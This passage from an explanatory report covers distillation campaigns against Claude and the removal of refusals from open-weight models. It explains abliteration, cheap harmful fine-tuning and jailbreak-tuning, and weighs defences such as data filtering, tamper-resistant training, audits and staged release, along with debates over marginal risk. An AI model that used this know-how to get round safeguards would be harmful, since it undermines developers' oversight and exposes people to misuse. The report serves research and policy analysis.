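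Some of the exchanges began with real customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly sent Claude requests from people who thought they were using those companies' own models, then showed them Claude's answers. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. The two companies' forwarded requests included surveillance records and working passwords. Those customers lost privacy whether or not Anthropic's outputs deserve protection.

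Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, account details and, in some cases, observations by other companies. For Moonshot, details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic's announcements don't include the underlying records. Since the accounts often belonged to proxy services, an accused company could accept the number of exchanges but deny ordering them, and outsiders would have difficulty deciding who was right.

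Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome because it competes with these companies. In February it used the campaigns to argue for keeping American export controls on advanced chips, claiming that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The number of exchanges isn't enough to establish that; someone would have to train the same model with and without Claude's answers and compare the results.

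### How providers resist copying

Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, so it can remove the whole network. It has built classifiers to recognise distillation and can require a user to prove their identity. It also gives users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. But this also prevents honest customers from inspecting the full reasoning when an answer looks wrong.

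These measures may send the copying elsewhere, because a provider can protect only its own model and a distiller needs only one capable model to copy. Zhipu tried to collect answers about cybersecurity from Claude Fable, a newer and better protected model, and gave up. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model because they considered their safeguards weaker. The chikungunya platform had redirected its refused requests in a similar way.

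### The advisory of 8 September 2026

The American government has made similar accusations. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. WaterISAC, a group through which water utilities share security warnings, gives the advisory's number as AA26-251A in *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

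The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that the agencies say the six companies have extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The models they drew on included versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies as calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy for developing models.

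The advisory partly supports Anthropic's account. Five of the six companies it names also appear in Anthropic's disclosures, and the agencies describe attacks on three other American developers. The sixth company is StepFun, while Xiaomi and SenseTime appear only in Anthropic's list. However, the agencies may have relied partly on records that the American companies gave them, in which case the two accounts aren't fully independent. "Critical core" is also a claim about how much the Chinese companies gained, which a count of tokens doesn't measure.

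### Whether distillation is theft

Fortune (2026) asked in February where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. The distillers asked Anthropic's model questions and kept the answers, as every customer does. Nobody copied the model's weights, and Anthropic still has the model. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* reports that even the agencies recognise distillation as a legitimate and useful research technique.

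Critics also object that American laboratories trained their own models on other people's books, articles and websites, often without asking the authors. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by writers whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. If a company may learn from a novelist's writing without permission, it is hard to see why another company may not learn from a chatbot's output.

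The comparison is strongest for the training itself. A novelist and a model's developer both invest in something that a competitor can imitate cheaply, and both may lose income to the imitator. But the comparison doesn't excuse how the distillers got the answers. A person who buys a novel and studies its style hasn't promised the author not to, whereas Anthropic's customers accept terms that forbid this use. The campaigns also involved false identities, which is fraud, and in some cases stolen cards and keys, which is theft. Training on answers that a customer paid for is more accurately called breach of contract.

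The label affects which remedies people expect to apply. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in Fortune that American export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation, even at this scale. A company that gets chips illegally and one that gets answers through fake accounts may both be catching up with American developers, but only the first is breaking those controls.

An AI developer has a weak contract claim against a company that never opened an account. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had collected them through apps and routing services. SenseTime may have made no promises to Anthropic about those transcripts. The people in the conversations also had reason to complain, since operators of such services often save and sell conversations without telling their users.

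## Removing safeguards from open-weight models and resisting removal

Providers can resist jailbreaking and distillation because every request passes through their servers. They lose that advantage when they publish a model's weights. Someone who wants an open-weight model to stop refusing can change the model itself instead of finding a clever wording for each request. They have their own copy, so they don't have to break into anything and at most breach a licence.

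### Refusals and abilities in the same weights

A developer first trains a model to acquire knowledge and skills, then adjusts the same weights to make it decline certain requests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities and typically adds a minimal "wrapper" on top of them. A model that declines to discuss a dangerous bacterium may therefore still contain everything it learned about bacteria.

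A simplified calculation shows why refusals are easy to undo. Suppose a model receives a dangerous request, and its next word will begin either a refusal or an answer. If the refusal word's score is higher than the answer word's by *d*, the probability of a refusal is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)). When *d* is 4, the model refuses 98% of the time. If further training moves *d* to −4, it refuses 2% of the time, though nothing it has learned about the subject needs to change. A real refusal depends on more than one word, but the training only has to make one kind of reply more likely than another, which takes far less training than teaching the model a subject.

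Someone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on examples in which it complies with harmful requests, or by editing the weights directly. During safety training, a model learns internal patterns that identify harmful requests, and a person who finds these patterns in the weights can cancel them. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* calls this "abliteration" and reports that it takes minutes on smaller models.

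The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) describes a test by Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, which sent more than 130 models hundreds of requests that a terrorist planning an attack might make. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 97 out of 100 for refusing consistently. An abliterated version, altered to stop it refusing, scored about 3. All 13 abliterated models failed the test. The scores measure whether a model gives users what they asked for, not whether anyone could act on it. Apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremists were using the models.

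Many unaltered models did badly too. Of the 134 models tested, 81 gave at least one complete answer, and at most 13 of those were abliterated. The answers also depended heavily on who users claimed to be. Users who said they were terrorists got a usable answer just under 2% of the time, compared with 16.9% for those who said they were safety researchers. Trained refusals can evidently be shallow even in models whose weights haven't been altered.

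### How little training removal takes

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises several experiments on removing refusals. In one, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. In another, Yang and colleagues removed refusals with roughly 100 examples. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Qi and colleagues needed as few as ten examples and spent less than $0.20.

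Qi and colleagues carried out the 20-cent attack on a hosted model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* uses this result to argue that restrictions on open weights don't address the more fundamental weakness, since most commercial providers also offer fine-tuning. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* instead concludes from much the same research that removing safeguards is "far cheaper and irreversible" when the weights are public.

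These examples don't show that removing safeguards is far cheaper on open-weight models than on hosted ones, because the attack on the hosted model also cost very little. The stronger argument is that their removal from open-weight models can't be reversed. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out that attackers can disguise harmful training data to get it past a provider's checks, but the provider can still delete the altered model afterwards. The developer of an open-weight model can't delete altered copies from other people's computers.

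Removing a model's refusals would matter less if it also ruined the model's abilities. In a study presented in August 2026, Hossain and colleagues tested whether it does on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. They tampered with each model in nine ways, changing its weights or internal representations. Some methods imitated a business fine-tuning a model on harmless data, while others deliberately trained it for harm. The team tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and method, because an attack that fails at one setting may work at another. They then chose the most harmful version that had lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

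An automated grader measured harm by scoring each answer from 0 to 1 for how fully it complied and how specific and convincing it was. Each of the 21 models had at least one version that scored above 0.74. The most damaging method was typically "jailbreak-tuning", which combines fine-tuning with ideas from jailbreak prompts.

When the team removed the 10% limit, some models scored as more harmful but had lost so much ability that they might have been of little practical use to an attacker. Even with the limit, a high score doesn't prove that an answer was correct, since a detailed and confident mistake could also score well. The 21 models were also small by current standards. The study shows that the refusals of all 21 models could be overcome while most of their ability remained, but it doesn't show that any of them could help someone build a weapon.

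Most people who want an altered model don't have to remove the safeguards themselves. Tse and colleagues note that a professional team can do it and publish the result for ordinary users to run, and thousands of such versions are already online. A defence therefore has to withstand the most capable attacker, since one success is enough to supply everyone else.

### Filtering dangerous subjects out of the training data

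A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford removed text about biology that could help someone make a weapon from the training data, then trained new models on the rest.

Their filter had two stages. The first flagged every document that contained two or more words from a list of technical terms, such as "pathogen". A small classifier then checked whether each flagged document dealt with the dangerous topics. Together, the two stages used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

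The word list alone flagged many harmless documents. In the last phase of training, which used a smaller selection of documents, it flagged 9.36% of them, and the classifier cleared nearly half of those. In the main phase, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the list had flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents. They preferred removing too much to missing something, so they also discarded a good deal of ordinary biology.

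The researchers trained each of their 6.9-billion-weight models on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models scored much lower on these questions than a model trained on the unfiltered text, and they did no worse on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) and 300 million tokens. The filtered models still resisted, withstanding more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best existing defences added after training.

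Three hundred million tokens is far more than the hundred or so examples that can remove a refusal, but it is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data. An attacker who trained for longer might well succeed. Casper and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same researchers, point out that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable text could be a bigger obstacle than getting the computing power, but they consider it unclear how much that would slow an attacker.

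Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing facts, because a language model can answer questions about a document in its prompt even when its training data contained nothing on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information from the user or from a search tool. They got some protection by adding "circuit breaking", which uses training to scramble a model's internal processing of chosen subjects. But none of the defences they tested stopped an attack that combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt.

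The attacker still has to find the right documents, and a filtered model may not help much with the search. Human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their own field, and the same could be true of models. Casper and colleagues knew of no study that had tested this directly in large models.

Casper and colleagues conclude from the existing studies that filtering builds more durable safeguards when developers remove an entire scientific or engineering field. It works less well for niche scientific topics and for simple behaviour such as writing offensive text. Computer security is particularly difficult to filter because attacking and defending a system require much of the same knowledge. Removing that knowledge would also make the model worse at programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

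Results are inconsistent even within biology. Casper and colleagues report that one version of filtering was ineffective when OpenAI's researchers applied it to the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used for filtering, so outsiders can't easily tell why it worked in one case and failed in another.

### Tamper-resistant training and unlearning

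Developers can't filter a finished model's training data without retraining it from scratch, but they can train it further to resist alteration. One approach is to simulate attacks during this training and adjust the weights to make the attacks less effective. Another is "unlearning", which aims to remove a model's knowledge of a chosen subject while keeping the rest.

These defences have generally performed much better in the papers that introduced them than in later tests. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attacked such defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps.

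The size of this gap is uncertain because one figure is in examples and the other is in steps. At 32 examples per step, 300 steps of training would use 9,600 examples, which is within the range the inventors claimed. Hossain and colleagues restate both figures in steps, which would make the gap very large.

The UK AI Security Institute warns in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025) that people can undo current tamper-resistant training in minutes with dozens of examples. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that fewer than 100 examples are needed to reverse unlearning. Tse and colleagues cite a study that broke leading unlearning methods with as few as ten examples, none of them related to the subject the model was supposed to have forgotten. These examples could not have retaught the subject,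 so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Tse and colleagues therefore describe unlearning as obscuring dangerous knowledge rather than removing it.

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with different published defences. One defence simulated the removal of refusals during training, and another used circuit breaking. All five versions exceeded the same 0.74 mark for harmfulness. The team used the weights that the defences' inventors had released, so the failures can't be due to poor reimplementation.

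Researchers test their defences against the attacks they have thought of, but an attacker can try others. Casper and colleagues observe that the defences trained on simulated attacks each covered only a narrow class of attacks. Researchers also tested their defences in different ways, so their claims are hard to compare. A weak test can make a fragile defence look durable, and Tse and colleagues warn that this can mislead the people who decide whether a model is safe to release.

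Some methods resist removal for longer but damage the model. O'Brien and colleagues left one prominent defence out of their experiments partly because earlier studies had found that it made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. It also resisted fine-tuning poorly. The same team tried training models on invented documents about dangerous topics, which can plant false beliefs in a model, but could not make this approach work well at scale.

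Casper and colleagues don't expect a permanent solution. Enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so in practice a defence can only make removing them hard enough to deter people. Raising the cost from a few dollars to a few thousand would deter many hobbyists. But it would do little to stop a well-funded group, and if that group published its altered model, the hobbyists could download it.

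### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that expects someone to remove a model's refusals needs to know what the model could do without them. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company investigated this for gpt-oss. OpenAI used what it calls "malicious fine-tuning", training the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, the two areas it chose to test.

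For biology, OpenAI put together tasks related to creating biological threats. It trained the model on them using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and gave the model access to a web browser during this training. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the player exploits weaknesses in a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

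OpenAI then compared the altered model with other open and closed models. The altered model performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" level for biological risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites OpenAI's finding that the altered versions did not reach the company's High thresholds.

Hossain and colleagues mainly measured whether tampering stopped a model from refusing, whereas OpenAI measured how capable its model could become. OpenAI's measurement is more useful for deciding on a release, because a developer can publish a model that can't do much harm at its worst, even though its refusals won't last. OpenAI was also a stronger attacker than most people who download the model, since few have comparable expertise or computing power.

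The test has limits, though. OpenAI ran it on a model it wanted to release, so it had a stake in the outcome. The results also apply to gpt-oss with the training methods and tools of August 2025, and people can now combine the same weights with better methods and tools.

The comparison with o3 also leaves out the fact that OpenAI can't control copies of gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because more people can alter it and nobody oversees how they use it.

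Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published results of harmful fine-tuning carried out before release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) observes that Meta generally gave no figures for the dangerous capabilities of its Llama models and that DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for R1, its best-known model at the time. This lack of reporting is likely to matter more as open-weight models grow. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capabilities more in larger models.

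Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to measure how hard it is to remove each new model's safeguards and to publish the result. Customers could then compare models on this measure. Developers would have to repeat the measurement after launch, because improved attacks would soon make the first result out of date.

### Audits and staged release

AISI, the British government body that contributed to the filtering research, has published a list of measures for managing the risks of open-weight models. Technical staff on its safeguards team rated each measure, giving what AISI describes as their best guesses. They judged two measures to be among the most important: filtering the training data to reduce the risk, and "full-access audits" to measure it. These audits give examiners the weights as well as the ability to send requests, so they can fine-tune the model for harm as an attacker would.

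The main measures on the list differ in how much they can still do after release.

| Measure | What it involves | Effect once people have the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Removing text on dangerous subjects before training | Continues, but users can supply the missing facts |
| Tamper-resistant training | Training the finished model to resist alteration | Dozens of examples can undo it |
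| Content filters | Publishing filters alongside the model | Users can switch them off, but they still prevent some accidents |
| Tracing models | Marking the weights, or working out which model an altered copy came from | Helps investigators until someone makes the effort to evade it |
| Full-access audits | Letting examiners alter and test the model | None directly; the findings inform the decision to release |
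| Staged release | Giving access to more people step by step | Ends when the weights become public |
| Withdrawal and replacement | Stopping downloads and offering a safer version | Slows the spread, but existing copies remain |

Another option AISI lists is not to publish a high-risk model's weights at all. This avoids many of the risks from altered copies, but it also prevents the research and independent use that open weights allow.

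Staged release is a compromise in which the developer might start with a small group of testers, then offer the model as a hosted service, and publish the weights last. At each step, the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or plans. Tse and colleagues recommend staged release for models whose risks are tolerable only with extra precautions, and recommend suspending the release of any model that crosses one of their "red lines" for unacceptable harm.

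A framework that Z.AI helped write gives the company's GLM-5.3 model as an example of staged release. Z.AI, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, cited the model's potential for harmful as well as useful work and first let vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered a programming interface, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This is a favourable account from an interested party, but it is still evidence that a company competing at the frontier can accept some delay.

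A staged release, in which the developer monitors use of the model before publishing its weights, can't reveal everything that people will do with the weights. Someone who plans to remove the safeguards has little reason to misbehave while the developer is watching and can wait until the weights are published. The trial period is better at revealing accidental problems and misuse by people who don't realise they are being monitored. Full-access audits partly fill this gap, because the examiners can do to the model what an attacker would do once the weights are public.

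### Methods without a frontier-scale demonstration

Researchers are looking for ways to publish part of a model without giving up all control of it. One proposal is to train the model so that its dangerous abilities are in separate modules, which the developer would leave out of the release. Downloaders could not unlock those abilities by removing the model's refusals, because they would not have the modules. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have so far demonstrated this method only at small scale.

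Other proposals would keep the weights encrypted or tie them to approved hardware, so that the model would run only with the developer's permission. Casper and colleagues note that existing systems for computing on encrypted data are practical for models with tens of millions of weights. Llama 3.1 405B is thousands of times larger. Such a restricted model is also not open-weight in the usual sense, and Casper and colleagues discuss these methods only as possible intermediate steps before a full release.

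Better evidence supports filtering training data, but it also comes mostly from modest models. O'Brien and colleagues' models had about one-sixtieth as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B, and the researchers did not intend them to compete with the best models of that size. They stopped training once the unfiltered model answered half of the weapons-related biology questions correctly, compared with a quarter expected from guessing. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can prevent a small model from acquiring a moderate amount of knowledge.

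Filtering dangerous material out of training data may work less well for larger models. They learn more from each example, so the few dangerous documents that a filter misses could have a greater effect. They may also infer dangerous facts from harmless ones. Casper and colleagues list both as open questions.

A direct test of data filtering would require training two leading models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars each. Companies may already have some of the evidence. AISI notes that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have reported looking into filtering harmful material from their training data, but they have not published details of their current methods or how well those methods work.

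## How much risk open release adds

Developers can't yet make an open-weight model's refusals permanent, so before publishing one they need to ask what it would let people do that they can't do already. This is the release's added risk, which most researchers call "marginal risk". Suppose fraudsters steal $100 million a year by email, and would steal $102 million if a developer published a new model. The added risk is $2 million a year, even if half the fraudsters switch to the new model, because fraudsters would have stolen the other $100 million anyway.

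Real cases don't come with such neat figures. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for making the comparison with whatever evidence exists:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
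4. Look for evidence of the difference that open-weight models make.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to any new risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The 25 researchers applied these steps to seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six incomplete. None of the six was enough on its own to show that open models had increased the risk, though that didn't make them wrong. Some of the researchers worked for Meta or Hugging Face, which publish or host open models, so they had an interest in setting a demanding standard of proof.

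### Phishing emails and software flaws

The table covers the six steps for two threats. The entries for software flaws summarise an early 2024 assessment by Kapoor and colleagues. The phishing entries apply the same method to a fraudster who writes to chosen victims.

| Step | Phishing emails | Finding software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A fraudster uses a model to write convincing messages | Individuals, small groups or states use a model to search software for flaws |
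| Existing risk | Fraudsters write by hand or use a hosted model | Attackers already have automated search tools, and one usable flaw is enough |
| Existing defences | Filters in email services and operating systems | Layers of protection, searches by defenders, and rewards for outsiders who report flaws |
| Evidence of a difference | Little for a single email, since filters can catch it whoever wrote it | No known case of malicious users succeeding with an open model |
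| Ease of new defences | Email services can improve their filters | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems |
| Main assumption | Filters can cope with more messages and better-written ones | Defenders keep getting the best tools and invest in using them |

An open-weight model adds little to a fraudster's ability to write one email, but it may add more to their ability to write ten thousand tailored ones, because no provider can notice the pattern and close the account. Tse and colleagues point out that providers can put hidden markers in the text their models generate, whereas the user of an open-weight model can strip them out. This makes phishing harder to recognise and investigate, although a filter that checks a message's sender and links doesn't need a marker. The added risk depends on how many extra messages get past the filters. That number is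 plausibly low, but nobody had measured it, and the phishing study that Kapoor and colleagues examined left out existing defences.

The argument that open release added little risk of attackers finding software flaws in 2024 rested mainly on the tools they already had. Programmers and intruders have long used "fuzzing", which means feeding a program large amounts of unusual input to see what breaks it. Keeping the model on a provider's servers might not have prevented much misuse either, because security teams routinely search for flaws too, and Kapoor and colleagues doubted that a provider could reliably tell them from attackers.

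This assessment is now dated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox, even if they didn't click on anything. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites this experiment but notes that after finding the flaw, an attacker still has to set up the website and get people to visit it. The experiment shows that an open-weight model can be used to build such a website, but it doesn't show whether criminals have used one this way.

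Many systems are easy to break into without AI, so existing risk also matters. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos is a wake-up call for AI*, compares powerful models to better lock cutters in a city where many bicycles have weak locks or none. He argues that more bicycles will disappear, "but only marginally so". The comparison works for attackers who choose the easiest targets, but it is less reassuring for a bank or power company with strong security, where better tools make the most difference.

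The same method can also lead to a high estimate of added risk. People have long been able to use Photoshop to fake sexual images of others without their consent, but it took some skill. Once somebody has fine-tuned an open image model to depict a particular person, almost anyone can make such images, in some cases on a phone. Kapoor and colleagues found several documented incidents and few promising defences, and judged the added risk considerable.

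The six steps were not meant to settle whether a developer should publish a model. They don't weigh the benefits of release against the risk, and they can't account for harms nobody has thought of. In 2026, Casper and colleagues still considered it unclear how much risk open-weight models would add compared with closed ones.

### When each release raises the baseline

Critics of judging releases by added risk object that each release becomes part of the existing risk against which developers measure the next one. If each new model raises expected harm by 5% over the previous level, every developer can truthfully call its contribution small, but after fifteen releases the expected harm has more than doubled. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario.

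OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 shows how the risk a model adds depends on what it is compared with. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical knowledge about biological risks. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, and the best models on the test came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. Gpt-oss added little risk compared with those models, but it might have added a great deal compared with the tools available in 2022.

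OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that the baseline for this comparison changes as new models are released, and that OpenAI made the comparison without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests.

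*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines for measuring the risk a model adds. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI, for example by assuming the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper's review of developers' safety policies found them inconsistent about which baseline applies. A reader told only that a model poses "no significant marginal risk" therefore can't tell whether it is harmless or merely no more dangerous than models already available.

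*Marginal risk is BS*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a developer can also make the added risk of each release look smaller by releasing more often, in smaller steps, at the same overall speed. Similarly, if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, it rises by about 10%, although no single company's increase looks alarming.

A comment under *Marginal risk is BS* gives a more extreme example, about AI that could kill everyone. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building such a system, and the first one built has only a 10% chance of being safe. With two developers, the chance of disaster is 86.4%. A third raises it to 89.28%, an increase of less than three percentage points. The third developer could call that increase modest, though the total is appalling. The numbers are invented and the example isn't specific to open weights, but it shows how a correct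 calculation of added risk can hide the total danger people face.

Calculating the added risk is still right for some decisions. If people can already download an equally capable model, withholding another does not protect anyone from that capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, recognises the danger of "risk creep" but warns that fixed standards could put careful companies at a disadvantage while less careful ones go ahead.

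GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* explains how a company can add to the total risk by relaxing its precautions, even when a rival has already done so. Some harms, such as those from bad medical advice, grow with the number of users, so a second careless company adds to them. One company's decision can also prompt many others to lower their standards at once.

The *International AI Safety Report* suggests combining the two measures. Developers or regulators would first set a limit on the total risk they consider tolerable, then check whether the risk added by each release would push the total past that limit. In the example of 5% steps, a limit of one and a half times the original level would allow eight releases and rule out the ninth. Added risk would still be useful for comparing releases, but many small increases could no longer add up unnoticed.

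Tse and colleagues take a similar approach in the framework they wrote with Z.AI. It has "red lines", "yellow lines" that give early warning, and an assessment of the risk that openness adds. They judge how close a model is to a line by considering its abilities, who might misuse it, the setting in which they would use it and how well society could cope. They acknowledge that nobody had yet set thresholds specifically for open-weight models. Even an agreed limit would bind only the developers who accepted it. If eight developers respected the limit and a ninth ignored it, the eight would have prevented nothing by stopping there.

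### Altered models on Hugging Face

The number of public models without safeguards has grown quickly. Hugging Face listed about 600 "abliterated" models in 2024 and more than 6,000 in May 2026, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report carried by WXXI News. One reason is that new software automates the removal of safeguards, which used to require a specialist.

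Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 models for July. That count also includes models labelled "uncensored" or tagged with the name of a removal tool, so it doesn't show that the number of abliterated models rose by 500 in two months. CBS News used a third method, searching the site for "abliterated", and got more than 8,000 results. These differences in counting are too small to explain the tenfold growth since 2024, but they may explain almost all of the smaller changes during 2026.

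These models are a small part of what the site offers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Hugging Face had more than 200,000 text-generating models in July 2025. The 6,500 models would be about 3% of even that older total.

The number of altered model files is a poor measure of harm, because one popular model can appear in dozens of altered versions that differ only in size or format, and someone who has one gains almost nothing from the rest. Some versions also work badly. CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at the US military academy at West Point, reports that removing refusals can measurably degrade a model, and that the result is uncertain for the largest models. Many unaltered models also answer dangerous questions, so an altered version doesn't always give its user something new.

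A download also doesn't show what the user intends to do with the model. WXXI News reports that law enforcement may use altered models to simulate terrorist attacks, and that security researchers use them too. Several people on X said they had used them to make pornography. The evidence of more serious misuse is anecdotal. In a chat room that supported Islamic State, someone claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy a building. The claim is alarming, but it doesn't show that the answer was correct or went beyond what a search engine would have found.

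The count could also understate the harm, since thousands of people can download one file. Others can use an altered frontier model without downloading it or owning the hardware to run it. In September 2026, SC Media described a company that sells access to altered open-weight models, including a version of GLM-5.3, through a web page or programming interface. The company says it wants to help defenders imitate attackers, but it had not introduced robust identity checks. Unlike a download, such a service has an operator who could keep records and close accounts.

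Hugging Face can remove altered models from its site. According to ConductAtlas' analysis, *Hugging Face Content Policy*, the company's rules ban malicious code and malicious AI models, and require users to reduce the risk of misuse before uploading anything that could generate child sexual abuse material or support terrorism. The company can delete content and suspend accounts, but it has considerable discretion over when to do so.

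Stokel-Walker reported on 11 November 2026 that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others remained. A model is easy to classify as malicious if its uploader advertises it for crime, but harder if it is a general-purpose model that no longer refuses requests, because the same file may serve a criminal, a novelist and a security team. Removing all models that no longer refuse would probably inconvenience the novelist and the security team more than the criminal. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told NPR that he was preparing for such a purge.

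Hugging Face also has its files scanned for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. The scans protect people from downloading files that would attack their computers, but they aren't designed to detect a model that will help a user attack someone else.

### The lag behind closed models

An open-weight model adds more risk when it offers something that people could previously get only from a provider able to refuse them. The further open models lag behind closed ones, the longer new capabilities stay available only from such providers. Most estimates of this lag come from Epoch AI, Britain's AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

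| Estimate | Open-weight models covered | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Models available by 2024 | 5–22 months, depending on the task |
| AISI, earlier internal tests | Models released January–September 2025 | 6–10 months on cyber tasks |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading models | About 4 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 | About 4 months on cyber tasks, 6 months overall |
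| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months on cyber tasks |

The figures for CAISI are calculated from release dates. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. It also found that GLM-5.2 would help develop attacks with its safeguards still in place.

The estimates agree fairly well, considering that the testers used different tasks. AISI's tasks included tests of particular skills and long attacks on simulated networks. None of the estimates covers closed models still in internal use.

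The lag can vary even within computer security. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, higher than the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored lower than both on a test of turning flaws into working attacks. Z.AI reported these results itself and had trained the model specifically to find flaws. But two outside security companies had already found that the model's predecessor matched leading American models at similar work, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

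Tests may also overstate how capable open models are. Lambert's *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (Interconnects, April 2026) argues that these models keep up better on well-known benchmarks than in varied work where a model has to act on its own.

A lag of several months gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before everyone has a model that can exploit them. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that a lag also helps against AI that might try to seize power. If closed models stay about six months ahead and are under control, they can warn people and help them prepare for a dangerous open model. The essay describes misuse by humans as the more troubling risk.

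This head start helps only defenders who can use the closed model. A hospital without access to Claude Mythos Preview, for example, would have had to rely on others to find and fix the flaws in its software, and then install the fixes itself. Four months may be far too short for old medical equipment, even if it is ample for a browser that updates itself.

The lag also puts a rough limit on what one developer can achieve by withholding a model. If an equally capable open model will appear elsewhere in four months, withholding delays open access to those capabilities by about four months. The delay could be useful if defenders use the time well. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a June 2026 warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as a sign that their cybersecurity agencies no longer think anyone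 can confine powerful offensive abilities to well-intentioned users.

### Whether to restrict release

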